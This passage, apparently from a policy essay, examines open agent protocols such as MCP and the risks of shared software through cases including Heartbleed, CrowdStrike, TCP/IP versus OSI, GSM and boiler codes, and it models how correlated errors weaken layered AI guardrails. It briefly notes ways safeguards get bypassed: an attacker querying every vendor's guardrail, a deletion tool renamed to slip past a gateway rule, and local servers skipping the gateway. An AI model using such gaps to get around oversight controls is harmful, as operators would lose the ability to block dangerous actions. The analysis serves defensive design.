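Changes to the protocol can also take a long time to reach everyone. According to release notes collected in *MCP*, the previous version might stay in use for "an undetermined amount of time". On release day, Anthropic was still rolling out support across its own products. The maintainers replaced one older method of connecting to remote servers in March 2025, but it will remain in the specification until at least July 2027. This gives developers time to adapt, but a design flaw could persist for years in old software. By contrast, Anthropic could replace Fable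 5's classifier for every user at once.

### Testing and blocking in one place

A common protocol makes outside testing much easier. Padilla could run the same 34 test modules on hundreds of unrelated servers because they all accept the same kinds of message. With proprietary connectors, a researcher would have to learn each company's format and might need its permission.

The project also has conformance tests for SDKs, and Model Context Protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp* reports that the official Ruby SDK passed all of them. This shows that the SDK follows the specification, but a developer can still use it to build a server that deletes the wrong files. The central registry of servers isn't a complete safety check either. Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) counted nearly 2,000 entries that November, when there were more than 10,000 published servers.

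Padilla recommends that registries show whether each server requires a login, and that SDKs require one by default for remote servers. MCP's designers originally planned for local servers, which the computer's operating system protects, but Padilla reports that the standard quick-start command now creates a remote server with no login. A safer default would protect many new servers even if their developers knew little about security, although existing servers would still need repairs.

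Companies can also use the protocol to control all their agents at once. Since July, requests to remote servers have had to include the tool's name in a header, where a gateway can read it without opening the whole message. A company could block the shared drive's deletion tool for every agent with one rule, instead of writing the same rule separately for Codex, OpenCode and Gemini. But the server's developer chooses the tool's name, so a rule against "delete" would miss a deletion tool called "tidy", and local servers can bypass the gateway.

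An MCP login extension lets a company use its central account system to decide which servers its employees can access. This should make it easier to cut off a flawed server for everyone. Employees also don't have to approve each connection, which is convenient but moves that decision to an administrator.

Controls like these are optional, and companies have to set them up well. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Microsoft employees, concludes that "capability exposure is easy to standardize, but trust is not." MCP's record supports that conclusion. The protocol has made agents easier to test and control from one place, but many public servers still lack basic protections.

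These measurements do not show whether agents would be safer with proprietary connectors, because Padilla, Shi and their colleagues examined only MCP servers. Private connectors may have the same flaws in checking inputs, and outsiders would be less likely to find them. To compare the two fairly, researchers would connect the same agent to the same email account and shared drive, once through MCP and once through proprietary connectors. They would give testers equal access to the code and record how many flaws the testers found and how long users waited for a working fix.

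## Do tools built on the same parts fail together?

The monoculture objection to open standards is about how many people each flaw affects at once, which counts of flaws and repair times would not measure. The name comes from growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

### Windows in 2003

In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued that so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that they could fail together. Windows had 94% of the American consumer market in 2002. Worms such as Slammer spread rapidly because nearly all the computers they reached had the same flaws. A fix for the flaw Slammer exploited had been available for six months, but many people hadn't installed it.

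Geer and colleagues distinguish redundancy from diversification. A hospital with a spare server has redundancy, which protects it if a disk breaks. But if both servers run the same operating system, one worm can disable both. To survive that, the hospital needs diversification, meaning a second server with different software.

"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in government or in any critical industry. Under that rule, a worm that targets one operating system could disable at most half of an industry's computers. The trade association that published the paper had warned about Microsoft's dominance since the 1990s, but the reasoning applies to any dominant supplier.

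### Two firms and one hiring algorithm

Monoculture can do harm even if nothing breaks, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved for hiring. Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to an employer. A firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a ranking from a vendor. A firm's own ranking is correct half the time and otherwise in random order. The vendor's is correct 53% of the time and otherwise random, but both firms would get the same list. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest person left on its list. On average, they get candidates worth this much (A's result, then B's):

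| | B ranks for itself | B buys the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **A ranks for itself** | 6.35, 6.35 | 6.31, 6.47 |
| **A buys the ranking** | 6.47, 6.31 | 6.33, 6.33 |

Each firm does better by buying the ranking, whatever the other does. Yet when both buy it, both do slightly worse than if neither had. The loss comes when a firm hires second, because it has to take the second candidate on the shared list. If it had used its own list, it would still get its first choice whenever the two firms disagreed about who is best.

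The loss in this example is under half a percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved only that such losses can occur. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and found no serious risk to overall welfare.

The risk may be greater for individual applicants, because one algorithm could reject the same person everywhere. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, if the firms had ranked people at random. But random ranking is a poor baseline, since some applicants were presumably a bad fit for the job and good recruiters would also have agreed about them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026),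 a paper by philosophers, questions whether a shared algorithm makes this kind of exclusion more likely. It gives more weight to the objection that relying on one algorithm discards information that several would provide.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's result doesn't apply directly to guardrails, because the platforms using them aren't competing for a scarce candidate. But the risk of being rejected everywhere does apply, since if every platform used the same guard model, someone whose harmless writing it flagged would have nowhere to publish it. Using different guard models might not help much. The three that Stranisci and colleagues audited often disagreed, but they still over-flagged text about the same groups.

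### Heartbleed and CrowdStrike

Companies that follow the same specification can each write their own code for it, but companies that share an implementation run the same code and so have the same bugs.

The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 was in an implementation of TLS, the open standard for encrypting web connections. The implementation was OpenSSL, a free code library that many websites use. An optional part of TLS, called Heartbeat, lets one computer check that another is still there by sending a short message with a stated length, which the other computer sends back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

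Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that this flaw in the OpenSSL library affected 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular, and at least 44 of the top 100. OpenSSL answered Heartbeat messages whose stated length was too large, although the standard required computers to discard them. Other TLS libraries, including GnuTLS and NSS, either discarded them or didn't support Heartbeat, so sites using those libraries followed the same standard and were safe from this flaw.

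The standard contributed to the risk, because even an optional feature that few people need can give attackers a way in. Ordinary web connections had little need for Heartbeat, but OpenSSL included it, and administrators could turn it off only by rebuilding the library.

OpenSSL's maintainers released a fix on the day they disclosed the flaw, and all but five of the top 100 sites were safe within 24 hours. But attacks began within a day, and almost two months later 3% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Technology companies then put money into maintaining OpenSSL. In *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, sarahbmyers argues that such money came in crises and was never enough. The few people who maintain a standard's most popular implementation can lack funding even when the standard itself is well funded.

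The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 involved a private company's product and no shared standard. CrowdStrike sells security software that watches for attacks. A bug in its automatic checker let through an update with faulty data, which crashed customers' Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update was live for 78 minutes. Mac and Linux computers weren't affected.

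Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare and government agencies. Geer and colleagues' cap on operating systems wouldn't have prevented this, because a product with a small share of all computers can still have a large share of the important ones.

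CrowdStrike withdrew the update quickly, but that didn't restart computers that had already crashed. About 99% of its Windows installations were back online by July 29, ten days later, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). Customers could choose to run an older version of the main program, but they had no such control over this type of update. CrowdStrike has since promised to give them more control and to send updates to a small group first.

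Companies that run AI guardrails could have the same problem. If a company can update a classifier for every user overnight, a faulty update could break it for all of them. Releasing changes in stages would reduce that risk but delay urgent fixes.

### Guardrails that miss one request in ten

Suppose a guardrail misses 10% of harmful requests, and a company adds a second that also misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful requests. In general, if each misses a share *p*, the share that gets past both is

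*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both guardrails miss exactly the same requests. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is

0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%.

Out of a million harmful requests, 55,000 would get through instead of 10,000. The second guardrail still helps, but it catches only 45% of what the first one misses, not 90%. Tomašev and colleagues propose layers of protection that they expect to be robust if the layers' failures are "largely uncorrelated". In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured layered safeguards and found that multiplying their separate miss rates understates how much gets through.

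Diversity has a different effect when each user has only one guardrail. Suppose ten vendors each serve a tenth of users, and each has a 5% chance of a serious accident in a given year.

| | Everyone uses one guardrail | Ten independent guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Users affected by one accident | 100% | 10% |
| Chance of at least one accident in a year | 5% | 40% |
| Average share of users affected in a year | 5% | 5% |
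| Chance that an attacker who tries every vendor finds a gap | 10% | 65% |

When tools are built on different parts, accidents are more frequent but smaller, and the average harm stays the same if it depends only on the number of users affected. But one large failure is often worse than ten small ones. A hospital whose systems fail can send patients to another hospital, for example, but not if that hospital's systems have failed too.

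The last row is about someone who needs just one vendor to make a mistake. If each guardrail misses 10% of harmful requests independently, the chance that at least one of ten misses a particular request is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Keeping the guardrails secret doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can send the same request to each vendor. If all ten used the same guardrail, the attacker's chance of success would be only 10%. Correlated misses therefore make this kind of search harder, even though they make layers weaker.

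Whether diversity helps depends on what the attacker wants. Someone spreading a worm wants to reach as many computers as possible, and differences in software make that harder. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon needs to get them from only one capable model, so more vendors give that person more chances to succeed.

Common minimum requirements can reduce those chances without making the guardrails identical. If nine vendors each miss 2% of harmful requests and a tenth misses 50%, an attacker who tries all ten finds a gap 58% of the time. Reducing the weakest vendor's miss rate to 2% would lower that figure to 18%, while improving only the other nine could not bring it below 50%.

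### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers had hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such mistakes are unrelated, using students at two universities. The students worked separately, from the same specification, and wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

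The researchers ran each version on a million random test cases. Six versions never failed, and the others were each right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 cases, at least two versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply this would have happened about 126 times. On two of the cases, eight versions failed at once.

The shared mistakes occurred at more than one university. Four programmers assumed they could compare two angles by comparing their cosines, which works in theory but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, at least two programmers forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson blamed the difficulty of the problem, not the specification, which other researchers had already used and helped to correct.

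The experiment covered one small program, and most of its programmers had less than a year's work experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that several versions used together can be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, not that they are useless. Some supporters of the method objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misdescribing the work.

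Results for code written by AI agents are similar. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions reduced average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently.

### Shared errors in language models

Kim and colleagues also compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, but accuracy mattered more than sharing a company. The more accurate two models were, the more errors they shared, even when they came from different companies.

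In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement probably comes from tempting wrong options, which would also fool people answering independently, but it is still a problem for anyone who relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. However, a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

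In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap suggests that measuring pairs can understate the risk that a whole group will fail together.

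A vote among more models therefore adds less than it seems to. If *n* models have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models that graded text had an average correlation of 0.391, which works out at 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, even a hundred judges would be worth only about 2.5. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

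Some high correlations are less worrying than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it a low probability, so even excellent forecasters make correlated errors. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports lower correlations, from 0.38 to 0.65, when five models did everyday calculations, and cites the partial overlap as a reason to combine the models.

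Choosing models that differ from each other can reduce errors a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts compress together, and used this to estimate how differently the models work. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen to be diverse on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

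Buying from a different company is a cruder way to avoid shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. The average correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But both models accepted a false claim almost as often in different-family pairs (8.9% of the time) as in same-family pairs (9.8%). With another way of reading the activations, both models made this mistake slightly more often in different-family pairs.

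The guardrail formula helps explain why. Given Gorbett and colleagues' correlations, two guardrails from the same family that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss 4.2%. Replacing the second with an equally good one from another family would reduce this to 3.3%. But if the replacement missed 15%, the pair would miss 4.3%, and the company would gain nothing from the switch.

These experiments mostly used ordinary questions, and guardrails may share more or fewer mistakes than models answering questions about law or mathematics. A company that wants two layers of guardrails can measure the overlap by running both on the same harmful requests and counting how many get past both. It needs the results for each request, because the overlap can't be calculated from the two overall miss rates.

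### A common standard without common code

Defenders of proprietary guardrails can't assume that separate companies will make different mistakes. Critics of open standards often overlook that companies can follow the same standard without sharing code. TLS had several independent implementations, and Heartbleed affected one of them. AI companies could likewise write their own code to enforce a common rule about deleting files, and a bug in one company's code wouldn't affect the others.

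Geer and colleagues themselves wanted standards. To reduce dependence on Windows, they proposed making Microsoft publish its interfaces and work with other companies on common specifications, so that customers could switch to competing products. They thought private interfaces had helped create the monoculture by locking customers in.

The danger of a monoculture in MCP comes mainly from its popular SDKs. A bug in one of them could affect thousands of servers built by unconnected developers. Independent SDKs would limit the damage, but each would need people to maintain it.

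*Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that using different models can't fix a flaw in the specification they all follow. Suppose a shared rule required agents to ask before deleting a file but didn't mention overwriting one. Ten companies could each implement the rule correctly and independently, and all ten agents could still overwrite the only copy of a budget with a blank file without asking.

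## How earlier technologies converged or fragmented

Even if the ten companies noticed that their shared rule ignored overwriting, they might struggle to change it, because other companies' software and contracts would depend on the old wording. Since the 1980s, economists have studied why people settle on one standard and why they sometimes stay with a poor one.

### How a worse standard can win

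A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes direct effects from indirect ones. Telephones have a direct effect because each new subscriber is another person to call, while computers have an indirect one because programmers write more software for popular machines. MCP's effects are mostly indirect, since popular AI products attract tool developers, and more tools make the products more useful.

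Gandal, an economist, gives a typical formula for the value of joining a network:

*U* = *a* + *N*ᵇ

Here *a* is what the product is worth on its own, *N* is the number of other users, and *b*, which is above 0 and at most 1, controls how much additional users matter. If *b* is 1, every user adds the same amount.

Suppose 15 people use an old standard worth 20 on its own, nobody yet uses a new one worth 30, and each other user of a standard adds 1 to its value. A hundred newcomers then arrive one at a time. The first compares 20 + 15 = 35 with 30 + 0 = 30 and joins the old standard. The next compares 36 with 30 and does the same, as does everyone after that. At the end, each of the 115 users gets 20 + 114 = 134. They would each get 144 if everyone used the new standard, but a person who switched alone would get only 30. Lock-in occurs when people stay with a standard because nobody would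 gain by switching alone, even if everyone would gain by switching together.

A dominant buyer could prevent this. If one company employed the first six newcomers and gave them all the new standard, the seventh would get 36 from the new standard and 35 from the old, and would choose the new one too. A government could get the same result with a mandate. Expectations alone might be enough, because newcomers who believed that all the others would pick the new standard would each expect 30 + 99 = 129 from it. Katz and Shapiro showed that a firm can become dominant simply because customers expect it to.

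Acting early is much cheaper. A subsidy of just over 5 would persuade the first newcomer to choose the new standard, but after all 100 had joined the old one, the next person would need more than 105.

Switching costs, such as new equipment and retraining, make people even less likely to move. If switching cost each of the 115 users 12, they would be right to stay, because moving together would gain them only 10 each. An inferior standard can therefore survive without anyone making a mistake. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, pointed out that incompatibility mostly hurts the first people to switch, which can hold back a good new standard. They also described the opposite problem, in which a new standard spreads too readily and strands people still using the old one.

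Chance can also matter, as Arthur showed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In his model, two equally common types of customer arrive in random order, and each type prefers a different technology. Suppose A's fans give up on it once B leads by eight users, while B's fans give up once A leads by four. After either happens, every newcomer picks the leader. Until then, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead by one user towards A or towards B, so A wins with probability 8 / (8 + 4), or two-thirds. B still wins a third of the time, although its fans' preference is only half as strong.

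Companies can avoid such a contest by making their products compatible, but they don't all gain equally. If one network has 90 users and another has 10, connecting them gives each user of the large network 10 new contacts and each user of the small one 90. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, and that firms with small ones tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

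### TCP/IP and OSI

The internet runs on TCP/IP, a set of protocols that researchers developed in the 1970s with money from the US Defense Department. Its official rival was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began in 1977. The Defense Department moved its own network, the ARPANET, to TCP/IP on January 1, 1983. ISO finished its general model of OSI that year, but many of the detailed protocols were still missing.

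Governments backed OSI anyway. In August 1988 the US Commerce Department published a mandate, GOSIP, that required federal agencies to buy OSI-compatible products from 1990. Agencies could still buy TCP/IP products as well, and many kept using TCP/IP. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

TCP/IP won mainly because it already worked and had users. From 1983 the University of California, Berkeley, included it in its version of the Unix operating system, so other universities could get it cheaply. The National Science Foundation then required TCP/IP on the academic network it launched in 1986. The US government helped both sides, since one agency was a dominant buyer for TCP/IP and another wrote a weak mandate for its rival, OSI.

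*MCP vs A2A in 2026* (2026), a blog post, cites OSI's loss to TCP/IP as evidence that the technically superior option almost never wins a standards contest. OSI's design was more rigorous on paper, but too few people used complete OSI products to show whether OSI would have worked better on a global network.

The contest was expensive for companies that trusted OSI, the official choice. Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, rebuilt its networking software around OSI, but customers turned out to want TCP/IP. Converging on TCP/IP had a drawback too, because its original addresses are 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion of them, fewer than there are people. Engineers published a replacement with longer addresses in 1995, which began the slow upgrade that Marlinspike complained about.

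### GSM and its American rivals

In the early 1980s, Britain, West Germany, France and the Nordic countries built different analogue mobile networks, so a phone from one did not work in most of the others. The US had a single analogue standard because its regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), required one.

Digital phones reversed this. Europe's telephone authorities set up a group in 1982 to design a common system, which became GSM. In 1987 representatives of 13 countries agreed to introduce it, and a European directive required governments to reserve radio frequencies for it. The first commercial GSM network opened in Finland in 1991. The reserved frequencies were decisive because operators couldn't use them for a rival digital system.

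The FCC let American mobile operators choose their own digital standard. Some chose D-AMPS, a digital version of the existing analogue system, some chose CDMA, which Qualcomm had developed, and others chose GSM. Customers who changed operator often had to buy a new phone, and most American phones didn't work in Europe. In 2000 Britain and Finland had about seven mobile subscriptions for every ten people, and the US had about four. The split in standards can't explain the whole gap, since Americans also had cheap landlines and often paid to receive mobile calls.

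American competition produced a valuable technology, CDMA, which lets many calls share the same frequencies at once and could carry more calls than GSM. Europe later chose a form of CDMA for its third-generation phones. A worldwide GSM mandate might have prevented operators from proving that CDMA worked. The United States and Europe converged on a common fourth-generation system from about 2010, but Verizon kept its old CDMA network running until the end of 2022.

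### Connected home devices

Smart lamps, locks and thermostats had no equivalent of the GSM directive. By the mid-2010s a buyer had to choose among radio systems such as Zigbee and Z-Wave, and among platforms from Apple, Google, Amazon and Samsung. A lamp that worked with one platform might not work with another.

Households buy such devices a few at a time, so there was no dominant buyer to insist on a standard. The companies with the largest platforms also had reason to keep them separate, because a customer with ten compatible devices was unlikely to replace them all. In *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, Morabito and Tatipamula (2026) describe fragmentation among connected devices in general as "a business model" rather than an accident.

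Connecting the devices was reportedly often the largest cost in a project. Some households bought a hub to translate between brands, which made them dependent on whoever ran it. Revolv sold one for about $300. Google's Nest bought Revolv in 2014, and the hubs stopped working when Nest shut down their service in 2016.

In December 2019, Amazon, Apple and Google agreed to develop a common protocol for smart home devices with the Zigbee Alliance, an industry group. The first version of the protocol, called Matter, came out in October 2022. Large companies sometimes support compatibility when it benefits them. None of the three had won the market, and all could gain if simpler products persuaded more people to buy. But the first version left out cameras and robot vacuums, and many older devices needed a separate bridge to work with it.

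### Which agent protocols have converged

Agent protocols have converged faster in some jobs than in others.

| Job | Main protocols | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting agents to tools | MCP | Largely settled |
| Passing work between agents | Agent2Agent (A2A) | Largely settled |
| Buying from shops | Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), Agentic Commerce Protocol | Still competing |
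| Finding agents and services | Agentic Resource Discovery, AGNTCY, AID | Still competing |
| Proving who an agent is and who authorised it | Web Bot Auth, KYA-OS and others | No clear winner |

A2A shows how rival protocols can merge. Google created it and gave it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. That August, IBM folded its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A, and its engineers joined A2A's steering committee. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already had MCP. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents A2A and MCP as complementary.

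Network effects explain much of this. The companies behind a few popular AI products also act rather like dominant buyers, because tool developers have to support the protocols these companies accept in order to reach their users. Anthropic had far fewer users than OpenAI when it launched MCP, so Katz and Shapiro's theory predicts that it would want compatibility. The theory explains less well why OpenAI adopted MCP in 2025. One likely reason is that OpenAI's customers immediately gained access to tools that other developers had already built.

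No government has required MCP or A2A, but official interest is growing. In October, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had reached 305 members, with NIST among the new ones. Cornejo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba transferred agent technologies to the foundation that month.

Shopping protocols are still competing. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, and Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) with Shopify, Walmart and other retailers in January 2026. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined UCP's technical council in April. Stripe therefore has a stake in both protocols, a sensible hedge if the winner is uncertain. Despite UCP's large backers, Rijo puts its adoption at just 26 sites.

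A shop and an agent that both use UCP may still be unable to do business. Each publishes a list of the features and versions it supports, and the software keeps only those on both lists. If none are left, the shop's server reports that the two are incompatible. A count of companies that support a protocol can therefore overstate how many of them can work together.

Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, finds the least agreement on identity and delegation. He runs two identity companies and so has an interest in that market staying open, but he compared software downloads and programming activity rather than announcements. Heavily promoted protocols were often not widely used. Web Bot Auth had the most downloads of the identity projects, but it shows only which agent is making a request. The FIDO Alliance's scheme would also show whom the agent represents and what that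 person allowed it to do.

### Too many protocols, or different jobs?

Some people see open protocols as a new source of fragmentation. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists many protocols, including three that share the initials ACP: IBM's former protocol, OpenAI and Stripe's shopping protocol, and one that connects coding agents to code editors. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told her that organisations were in a "land grab". She notes that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which services they find, so companies have a commercial reason to want their own discovery protocol.

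Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, sees less duplication than the number of projects suggests. One IETF group is developing a way for publishers to say whether AI companies may use their content, while a different group, which works on Web Bot Auth, is handling how to verify which company's software is visiting a site. PYMNTS, in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), similarly expects several shopping protocols to work together and thinks merchants would be wrong to wait for a single winner.

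Both views have some support. The three ACPs had different purposes, so counting names exaggerates the conflict, and UCP can send its messages through either MCP or A2A. But UCP and the Agentic Commerce Protocol both let an agent complete a purchase, and a small shop would have to pay to support both or lose some customers. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026) reported that discovery protocols also overlapped as of April 2026, though work on them was helping to separate tasks such as locating an agent and checking who runs it. Agent Community maintains AID, one of the competing discovery protocols.

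Agreement on a protocol also doesn't guarantee that customers can leave a supplier. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* (2025) compares MCP with Android, Google's open-source phone system. Phone makers could use Android freely, but those that wanted Google's app store had to install other Google apps. The EU fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018, partly over this practice. AI companies could do something similar by running agents on their own servers, where their own search and file tools respond faster than outside tools connected through MCP. A customer who built a business around the faster tools would find it hard to switch suppliers, even though every connection used an open format.

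Morabito and Tatipamula worry about settling on a protocol too early. AI models change within weeks, while a robot or medical device may stay in use for decades, so a poor protocol built into one would be very hard to replace. They want these machines to share protocols that engineers can revise without breaking older equipment.

### Limits of the comparisons

All three earlier technologies eventually converged, at least partly, which may make convergence seem more likely than it is. Electrical plugs still differ between countries after more than a century. People tend to forget the standards that lost. Arthur mentions a fifteenth-century clock in Florence cathedral whose hands run anticlockwise, a design that clockmakers abandoned after about 1550. He suspects that many forgotten technologies would have been as good as the winners if people had developed them as much. Faveri and colleagues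 tried to correct for this bias by studying failed as well as successful attempts at interoperability, in fields that included nanotechnology and environmental data.

MCP is also only two years old. In 1988, five years after the ARPANET adopted TCP/IP, the US government still thought OSI would win.

Incompatible standards are probably less of a problem for AI agents than they were for phones. A phone needed extra radio hardware to use another network, whereas an application can often support a second protocol with more code. This makes it easier for rival protocols to coexist and for customers to abandon a bad one.

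The comparison is weakest for safety baselines because network effects do little to spread them, so a common safety rule is more likely to need a dominant buyer or a mandate. A government could, for example, buy only agents that require confirmation before a permanent deletion, but this would achieve little if officials could buy the approved product and keep using another, as happened under GOSIP.

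## What common standards did for safety in earlier technologies

GOSIP failed as a mandate, but nobody was hurt when officials ignored it. The common standards for steam boilers, payment cards, Wi-Fi, email and random-number generators affected safety more directly. Some prevented a great deal of harm, though at least one probably caused harm.

### Steam boilers

In 1880, boiler explosions killed 259 people in the United States and injured 555, according to an insurer's records in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. The insurer counted 170 explosions, while *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), gives 159. ASME was founded that same year. Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction* puts the toll in the early 1900s at 400 to 500 deaths a year, though American industry was also using many more boilers by then.

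In March 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and injured 117. Massachusetts appointed a board to write boiler rules, which came out in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. Ohio, Michigan and other states then wrote their own, so manufacturers had to satisfy different rules in each state. ASME formed a committee in 1911 and published a common code in 1915.

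The code set a factor of safety of 5 for new boilers. If a boiler's shell would burst at 600 pounds per square inch, its owner could run it at no more than 120. Eight of the ten jurisdictions that Cook compares had adopted ASME's figure by 1921, and Massachusetts used the same number under its own rules. The rules for old boilers varied more. For one more than 20 years old with overlapping plates, which can hide cracks, Massachusetts required a factor of 6, California 5.5 and Ohio 4.5. Ohio therefore allowed an old boiler that would burst at 600 pounds to run at 133, a higher pressure than it allowed in an equally strong new one.

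Insurance companies did much of the enforcement. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, inspected the boilers it covered because it had to pay if they exploded. *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (Fitch, c. 1916) estimates that boiler insurers spent roughly half of their premiums on inspection. Inspectors found 1.69 million defects between 1906 and 1915, about 184,000 of them dangerous.

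State law applied even to boiler owners who had no insurance. California adopted ASME's boiler code in 1917 and accepted an insurer's inspection in place of its own if the inspector had passed an exam. In 1919 inspectors from several states and cities formed the National Board, which C.O. Myers described as the "enforcement body" for ASME's code committee. He wanted "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". Western manufacturers had worried that they would lose their market to eastern firms under a national code. Cook reports that California's largest boiler maker built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, and 30% more cheaply, although wartime demand may have helped.

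Deaths fell greatly in the long run. The National Board's incident reports for 1992 to 2001 recorded about 130 deaths from boilers and other pressure vessels, or 13 a year, in a much larger population. The code accounts for only part of this decline, because electric motors also replaced steam engines in most workshops, and steel and automatic controls improved.

Insurers had also been inspecting boilers for almost 50 years before the code existed. By Cook's figures, Hartford found 5.9 dangerous defects per 100 internal inspections in 1920, down from an average of 16.9 from 1866 to 1919. The code could explain little of that drop, because it had covered new boilers for only five years and boilers can last for decades.

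Steamboats provide better evidence on the effect of a law, because historians have estimated how far people travelled on them. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) calculates yearly accident rates for boats on America's western rivers. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a much stricter one in 1852. The table shows averages of these yearly rates.

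| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 44.5 | 238 |
| 1848–1852 | 8.2 | 105 |
| 1853–1857 | 2.4 | 19 |
| 1858–1860 | 2.2 | 42 |

Boiler explosions became 82% less frequent before the strict law, and another 71% less frequent in the five years after it. Langlois and colleagues credit the earlier improvement partly to better equipment, such as pumps that kept boilers full while a boat was docked. Owners also had more reason to supervise their crews as each boat came to have fewer owners. In the 1830s the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study explosions, and some of its experiments involved blowing up boilers in a quarry. Langlois and colleagues suspect that this kind of research did more for safety than regulation did.

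Locomotives had a separate federal inspection system. *Running out of steam* (2007) suggests that the system sharply reduced defects through the 1920s, but the gains were expensive and stalled after 1932.

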